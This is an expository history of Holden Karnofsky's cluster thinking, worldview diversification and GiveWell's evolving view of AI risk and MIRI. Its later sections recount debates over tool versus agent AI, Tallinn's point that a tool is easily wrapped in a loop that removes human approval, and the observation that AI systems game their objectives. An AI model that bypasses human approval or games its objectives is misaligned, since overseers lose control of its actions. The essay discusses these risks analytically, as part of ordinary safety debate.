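Together the discounts cut A's estimate to a quarter of its original value and B's to one 8,000th. B still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which can easily happen when the estimate counts all the people who might ever live in space.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts but asks separately what each one implies. A's estimated value is good and the estimate is fairly reliable, which counts strongly in A's favour. B's estimated value is higher even after the discounts, but the estimate is so uncertain that this counts only a little in B's favour. The quality of the organisation, expert opinion and past record all favour A, so the cluster thinker chooses A.

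The limit depends on robustness, meaning how likely a conclusion is to hold up given more information and better models. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Karnofsky limited the influence of uncertain claims in this way without treating them as improbable.

He usually added "regression to normality", the principle that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument must be. One way to apply this is to include "conventional wisdom is correct" among the models.

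### The case for each style

Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking was that one bad guess can make the result of a long chain of reasoning badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had defended cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions that he considered each 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of success between about 0.1% and 11%. If one proposition really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the result is at least 50,000 times too high. Forgetting a step also makes the result too high, so mistakes tend to favour unusual plans.

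He also appealed to forecasting, where Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock both favour combining many perspectives over relying on one big idea. If one component of a forecasting system differs from the others by a factor of ten billion, it probably contains a coding error. However, forecasters regularly find out which of their models work, and donors to long-term causes rarely do. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for using several models than for any particular way of weighting them.

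Another argument was that people cannot reliably correct for their own impaired judgment. A drunk person who thinks of an excellent reason to jump from a height cannot rely on adjusting the conclusion for drunkenness, because the same impaired mind would make the adjustment. A fixed limit on strange arguments is safer. Karnofsky saw a similar danger in violent fanatics, who let one distant goal justify terrible acts. He thought the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends must be. He admitted that this is not a complete defence, since conventional opinion can be badly wrong.

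Karnofsky nevertheless believed that the world needs more sequence thinking, even more than it needs cluster thinking. He thought people in effective altruism adjusted their views too little toward what is normal, but most other people did so far too much. When reasoning is explicit, others can find the faulty step, and it can lead to true conclusions that conventional wisdom would have blocked. He had at first resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones.

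He therefore recommended sequence thinking for generating and exploring ideas, and cluster thinking for making the final choice. He would also back a promising idea that was probably flawed if doing so helped people test and improve it. He said he had started GiveWell in this spirit.

### The formal version

Karnofsky tried to make the approach more precise in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). Let e_i be the expected value of an action according to model i. Improving the model would change this estimate, and u_i is the standard deviation of the possible improved estimates. If the distributions are normal and uncorrelated, then

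combined value = Σ(e_i / u_i²) / Σ(1 / u_i²)

When there are only two models and one is the prior, this is the same as the earlier formula for adjusting a single estimate. It too limits the effect of an extravagant claim only if larger claims are more uncertain.

Karnofsky contrasted two bets that each seem to be worth $50. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other returns $100 if an unfamiliar business goes public, which an investor guesses is 50% likely. If the investor has a poor record, that record can serve as a second model, implying a loss of $20 with an uncertainty of $20. If the uncertainty of the original $50 estimate is $1 for the coin and $100 for the business, combining it with the second model gives about $50 for the coin and −$17 for the business, so the investor should take only the coin bet.

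Beckstead tested the formula on two models that disagree sharply. One estimates 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other estimates 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100:

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11 / 0.0101 ≈ 1,089

He thought that the second model should dominate, because it implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Karnofsky defended the result, arguing that the second model gives low values a very small probability, but the first gives high values a far smaller one. Karnofsky thought the answer seemed wrong only because the two distributions hardly overlap.

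But the lack of overlap is a serious problem. The formula's answer of 1,089 is about 9 standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so it is extremely unlikely under either model, yet the formula gives it an uncertainty of only about 10. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, offered a better response. He argued that when two models give such different estimates with little uncertainty, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the donor should re-examine the assumptions.

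Beckstead proposed instead weighting each estimate by the probability that its model is right, which gives 5,500 if the two models are equally likely. Karnofsky agreed that this suits cases where only one model can be true. His own models were overlapping ways of thinking about one decision, such as a calculation and a track record. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't make 1,089 believable.

Cotton-Barratt also noticed that Karnofsky's longer worked example labelled medians as expected values. The two can differ enormously when a distribution has heavy tails. One of the models had a median of about 22,500 and a mean of about 156 billion. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and gave both sets of figures. When he made one model much more optimistic and more uncertain, the combined median fell from 961 to 896 and the combined mean rose only from 5,289 to 5,310. Cotton-Barratt thought this mean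 had more than doubled, apparently because he read the figure for a different variant. But he was right that one of Karnofsky's methods of combining models could let a very vague model shift the mean arbitrarily far, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped with the mathematics, agreed.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent. Two equally uncertain estimates of 1,000 and 10,000 average 5,500, but adding a near-copy of the first model lowers the result to 4,000, even though the copy adds no real information. Karnofsky accepted the criticism and suggested tracking the covariance between models, which measures how much their errors move together. He considered his formula an illustration of his thinking and very poorly suited to making decisions.

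### Scale and rationalization

Wiblin, who worked at Giving What We Can, thought cluster thinking could ignore scale. He imagined a donor who believes that the solar system is all that exists and rates a space-colonization charity five out of five for potential impact, but still prefers another charity. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The score cannot rise, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking would fail less often, but that its worst failures would come when the stakes were highest, which could lower the average outcome.

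Karnofsky replied for GiveWell that an ideal reasoner could react to the discovery this way. He also denied that cluster thinking gives up average results for typical ones, arguing that in cases like impaired judgment, sequence thinking leads to choices that are clearly irrational, not just unlucky. His reply works if the main doubt is whether the charity affects colonization at all, because learning that the universe is larger doesn't resolve that doubt. But if a donor has good evidence that the charity makes a difference, the discovery should matter, and a five-point scale would hide its importance.

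Helen Toner, another commenter, worried about rationalization. Someone who gives a new reason whenever a critic refutes the last one may be weighing many perspectives or making excuses. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook each for the other. Until he knew more, he gave such a person's view intermediate weight. That is a reasonable way to treat other people, but it does little to guard against one's own rationalizing, which worried Beckstead at least as much.

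Shulman suggested a remedy within sequence thinking, which was to make the strongest case for each cause. Estimates for different causes often differ enormously because people count the most ambitious benefits of one and only the direct benefits of another, so this should bring the estimates closer together. Karnofsky agreed that it would help but thought guesses about long-run effects could still outweigh everything else. Shulman's method has the advantage that other people can check each step.

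### Worldview diversification

The essay's approach carried over to the Open Philanthropy Project. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy would put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, instead of putting everything behind its best guess.

He used chickens to illustrate the difficulty. GiveWell estimated that $100 given to the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the loss of about one year of human life. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. A donor who values a hen's year as much as a human's should then consider the campaigns 10,000 times as good as bednets. A donor who values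 it a hundredth as much should still consider them 100 times as good, while one who thinks chickens don't matter should consider them worthless.

Karnofsky's main argument for spreading the money across worldviews was diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and giving ten times as much to any one of them achieves only twice as much. If one grant to an ordinary worldview does 1 unit of good, ten grants to the best one do 10 units, while one grant to each does 5 + 9 = 14.

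With these numbers, spreading the money is better only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. In the chicken example, the gaps between worldviews are far larger. Karnofsky acknowledged that differences of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. All things considered, though, he tended to think the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable in expected value. He attributed this to something like cluster thinking, so the argument for diversification partly depends on the reasoning in his 2014 essay.

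Karnofsky also gave a reason to diversify that does not require comparing the worldviews. People with different values who did not yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would also fund the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain far more. He thought diversification made sense for large funders, but not for someone giving $100,000 a year or for anyone highly confident that one cause is best.

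GiveWell still uses a form of cluster thinking within its narrower field. Its December 2023 statement on uncertainty cited the 2014 essay and said the essay's arguments still held. Cost-effectiveness estimates remained GiveWell's most important consideration, but discounting each input cannot correct a model that leaves out an important benefit or harm. The staff therefore also ask whether experts they trust like a programme and whether the charity has a good record, and they don't always convert the answers into the same units. GiveWell acknowledged that it had not yet worked out how to weigh these other considerations consistently across grants. None of the decision-makers it consulted in finance and philanthropy would rely entirely on a quantitative model. GiveWell also planned to give ranges more often. For example, it estimated that a bednet campaign in Uganda was 18 times as cost-effective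 as giving cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times.

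## From rejecting the Singularity Institute to investigating AI risk

Readers asked GiveWell several times what it thought of the Singularity Institute, a small California charity. The Institute expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more capable than people, and it wanted that AI to be "Friendly", meaning that its goals would broadly fit with what humans want. Karnofsky answered briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

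A reader named Paul Crowley asked how any charity helping people alive today could compete with even a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky accepted the comparison if taken literally, but he hadn't heard of any project that he expected to reduce the risk more than ordinary good works do. He was also bothered that the usual arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good regardless of the plan or who carried it out.

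Beckstead compared the problem to voting. A vote in a swing state might have a one in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, yet few people think voting is foolish. The same chance of reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth about seven lives, counting only the 7 billion people then alive. Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he could not confidently put the Institute's chance of success above any number, however small. Beckstead pointed out that ignoring the risk was also a choice, and a harmful one if the probabilities were higher than they seemed.

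### The 2011 interviews

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. According to Karnofsky's notes, the Institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for more money. He told the staff that he already agreed with many of their controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence. His doubts were mainly about the team, which had few publications and no patents or commercial products. He thought that if its members had rare insight into AI, they should be able to prove it by building something harmless and useful, such as translation software. The staff feared that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI could work against their mission. They agreed with him that a tiny chance of success was not a good enough reason to fund them.

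The staff mentioned a supporter, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky spoke to him that May. In the edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, when even premature research is better than nothing. Karnofsky thought it was more like trying to design Facebook before the computer existed.

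Amodei, who had joined the call, questioned Tallinn's comparison of the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected, and trying to defuse it might set it off. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened.

In further emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky imagined a general AI that worked like Google Maps, where the user states a goal, the program reports a plan and its likely results, and the user decides what to do. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that kept asking for the best next step and taking it. His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet in order to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected competing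 groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

Karnofsky agreed that turning a tool into an agent would probably be easy. He was more worried about a person using the tool to seize power, and he thought research on Friendliness would not help, because a greedy user would ignore it. This is a reasonable point about malicious users, but it leaves out well-meaning ones who would turn a tool into an agent to save time.

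### The 2012 critique

GiveWell Labs was free to recommend the Institute but did not plan to. Karnofsky explained why in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. GiveWell endorsed the decision, but he asked readers to attribute the specific arguments to him alone.

Karnofsky's first objection was that an AI designed to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. The formal goals might not match what the designers meant, or the designers' values might have terrible consequences they had not foreseen. The goals might also be right but the AI's model of the world wrong. He cited a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, that cryptographers still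 make mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice. He thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that the Institute's plan allowed for no experiments before the AI was switched on.

He also accused the Institute of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, for a person to judge. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no overall goal that it could advance by deceiving its user. Researchers could use it to study Friendliness and test a design before letting any agent act. He thought people should expect general AI to work as a tool too, since almost all existing software could run that way.

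Finally, Karnofsky thought the Institute's scenario was too specific, because it depended on a sudden jump to general AI. He expected specialised systems to improve steadily and perhaps change the world so much that earlier theories became irrelevant. Programmers also tended to judge a system's intelligence by how useful its answers were, so making AI intelligent and making it friendly might be much the same task. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

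Karnofsky gave no calculation for either figure and admitted he had no tight argument for the first. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. That is a good reason to doubt the number, though a much lower chance of extinction would still justify Karnofsky's demand for testing.

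The rest of the essay was about the organisation. Karnofsky thought the Institute had weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and made little effort to seek out tests it might fail. He also thought its staff considered themselves unusually rational without good evidence, and spent most of their time on things other than AI research. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund reserved for that purpose and wait for better options.

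Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director since November 2011, read a draft of Karnofsky's criticisms and conceded that they were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment he listed recent reforms, including a strategic plan, a donor database and regular checks of the bank accounts, and said the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function." As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. He said many of the reforms came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and blamed the delay on poor rationality rather than a lack of money.

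In a fuller reply that July, Muehlhauser argued that the case for the Institute didn't require a sudden jump, only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what people want, and that early research could improve the odds of a good outcome. Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms had less force against this broader mission. But he thought donors had less to check when the mission was broad, so they needed stronger evidence that the team was exceptional.

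### Would AI remain a tool?

In June 2012, Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He pointed out that even Google Maps cannot examine every route. A system that plans for the whole world would have to search selectively, and its plans would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. It would also need to understand the user's wishes, predict the results of each plan and explain them, and nobody had said how to do any of this safely.

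Explanation was a particular difficulty. A chess computer's full reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions, so a useful explanation has to be selective, and choosing what to tell people influences them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. He concluded that a safe tool would require much the same expertise as a safe agent.

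He also disputed that software normally waits for approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that requires their input and overlook the rest. Programmers generally require human approval only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

In the comments Karnofsky proposed a procedure for testing his idea on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general AI devised by the researcher Marcus Hutter:

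1. Calculate the best plan and print it in readable form, without any code that could carry it out.
2. Ask the program about the plan's effects, and change its goal until the plan looks safe.
3. Have people carry out the plan by other means.
4. Repeat until the plans are reliably good, and only then automate more of the process.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only pursue goals defined over its own sensory inputs, not the outside world, and that people would be unable to read its internal model. His objection undermines step 2, because asking about effects is useful only if people can trust and understand the answers.

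Karnofsky's forecast that general AI would normally be a tool has not held up. By 2026, AI agents that browse the web, write and run code and complete long tasks were in wide use. Many worked much as Tallinn had described, with a simple program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next action and carries it out. Karnofsky's call for experiment and feedback has held up better, since researchers have learned a great deal about how AI systems fail by testing working models, which nobody could have done in 2012.

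### The meetings of 2013 and 2014

The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and shifted its focus to technical research. That October, Karnofsky brought Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, to meet Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), includes a long argument about how far testing can be trusted. Yudkowsky said that 10,000 successful trials in simulation don't guarantee success in the real world, because the conditions are different. An AI that became much more capable, or rewrote its own code, would face conditions nobody had tested. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust and doubted that MIRI's more logical approach would work for human-level AI.

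MIRI (2014) reports in its summary of the disagreements that Steinhardt and Amodei considered one of Yudkowsky's main worries implausible. Yudkowsky feared that an AI told to increase the number of smiling faces might fill the universe with them instead of making people happy. The basic worry was sound, because AI systems often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted, though nothing on that scale has happened.

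Karnofsky expected that people would solve many of the hardest safety problems later, with more advanced tools. Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop too quickly for this, and that an AI able to help so much might not be safe itself. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it would be relatively easy to rally support for safety work, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard.

When Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again on 16 January 2014, he had become much more favourable to the cause. Yudkowsky asked him how much money he would need to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI, and Karnofsky said less than Good Ventures had. In the highlights, which MIRI published as *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he called existential risks "a great opportunity" with not nearly enough funding. But he complained that many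 people put these risks first without checking whether others were already working on them, and Yudkowsky agreed.

They differed more over which disasters mattered. In the full transcript, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *Conversation on existential risk*, Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards that stayed flat for most of history and then shot up. He thought this rise was so recent and poorly understood that any unprecedented disaster might end it for good. He therefore saw little point in separating extinction risks from other global catastrophes. Yudkowsky accepted this for climate change and bioterrorism, where extinction was a small part of the danger. But he thought something unlike anything happening at the time, such as a self-improving AI, would probably decide humanity's future. When Yudkowsky asked whether their whole disagreement stemmed from how they pictured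 AI, Karnofsky said that was possible.

### Ranking the catastrophic risks

GiveWell began a brief first investigation of AI risk that same month and interviewed computer scientists for it. The investigation was one of a series on possible catastrophes, and its write-up was still unfinished in June, when GiveWell published a provisional ranking in Alexander Berger's post *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014). Berger thought that, by GiveWell's criteria for causes, the risks as a group were important and neglected but not very tractable.

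Berger was less worried about natural disasters than about new technology. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. He acknowledged that this reasoning is open to doubt, because only a species that survived could make it. But his figures for individual natural risks also tended to be low. Humanity's long survival is no evidence about the risks from technologies that are only decades old.

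| Risk | What GiveWell found | Provisional rank |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (pandemics and biological weapons) | About $5 billion from the US government in 2012, but little from foundations | 1 |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | About $10 million a year for research worldwide | 2 |
| Artificial intelligence | Investigation incomplete, and staff disagreed | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons | Extreme possible harm, but tens of millions of dollars a year from philanthropists | – |
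| Climate change | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year from US philanthropists | – |
| Asteroids | Roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of a possible global catastrophe in the next century | – |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Under a 1% chance per century of one causing major crop failures, and no way to prevent it | – |
| Geomagnetic storms | Sources disagreed widely about the damage to power grids | – |

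Berger thought the top three might each have at least a 1% chance of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, though he stressed that this was hard to quantify. He wanted to study geoengineering and how to govern it, not to promote its use.

Berger was hesitant about AI and expected to give it less money than the other two. Most academic AI researchers seemed unconcerned about powerful autonomous agents, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had found no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that justified their lack of concern. He thought it could be worth paying for such an assessment, even if it concluded that the AI researchers were right.

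Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He wanted well-funded, full-time work on how to prepare for major advances, with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and believed no such effort existed. He guessed that researchers were neglecting something useful, though they might have had good reason to think that preparation could wait.

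He wrote that the stakes were large enough to justify work even with a relatively low probability of success. This sounds close to the argument he had rejected from the Institute's supporters. In 2010, however, he had felt unable to give any minimum for the chance of success, whereas GiveWell had now compared several risks and found few other funders for this one. But GiveWell's 1% figure was still a guess about the danger, and it did not measure how much a grant could reduce that danger.

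### The change of mind

In a September 2016 post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky described how his views had changed. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern and weren't bothering to answer people who worried about the risks. He had thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. As he got to know the field better, he concluded that there were no such strong counterarguments.

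This was a good reason to take the risk more seriously, because he had been relying on the experts' silence as evidence. It did not show that MIRI had the right solution, but he could fund work on the problem without accepting MIRI's whole theory. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, $500,000 for general support, despite strong reservations about its research. Amodei, who had doubted the Institute's concepts in 2011, was by then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy's staff later spent more than 100 hours trying to explain the case for MIRI's theoretical work in more detail, and found that several of their versions did not capture MIRI's views very well.
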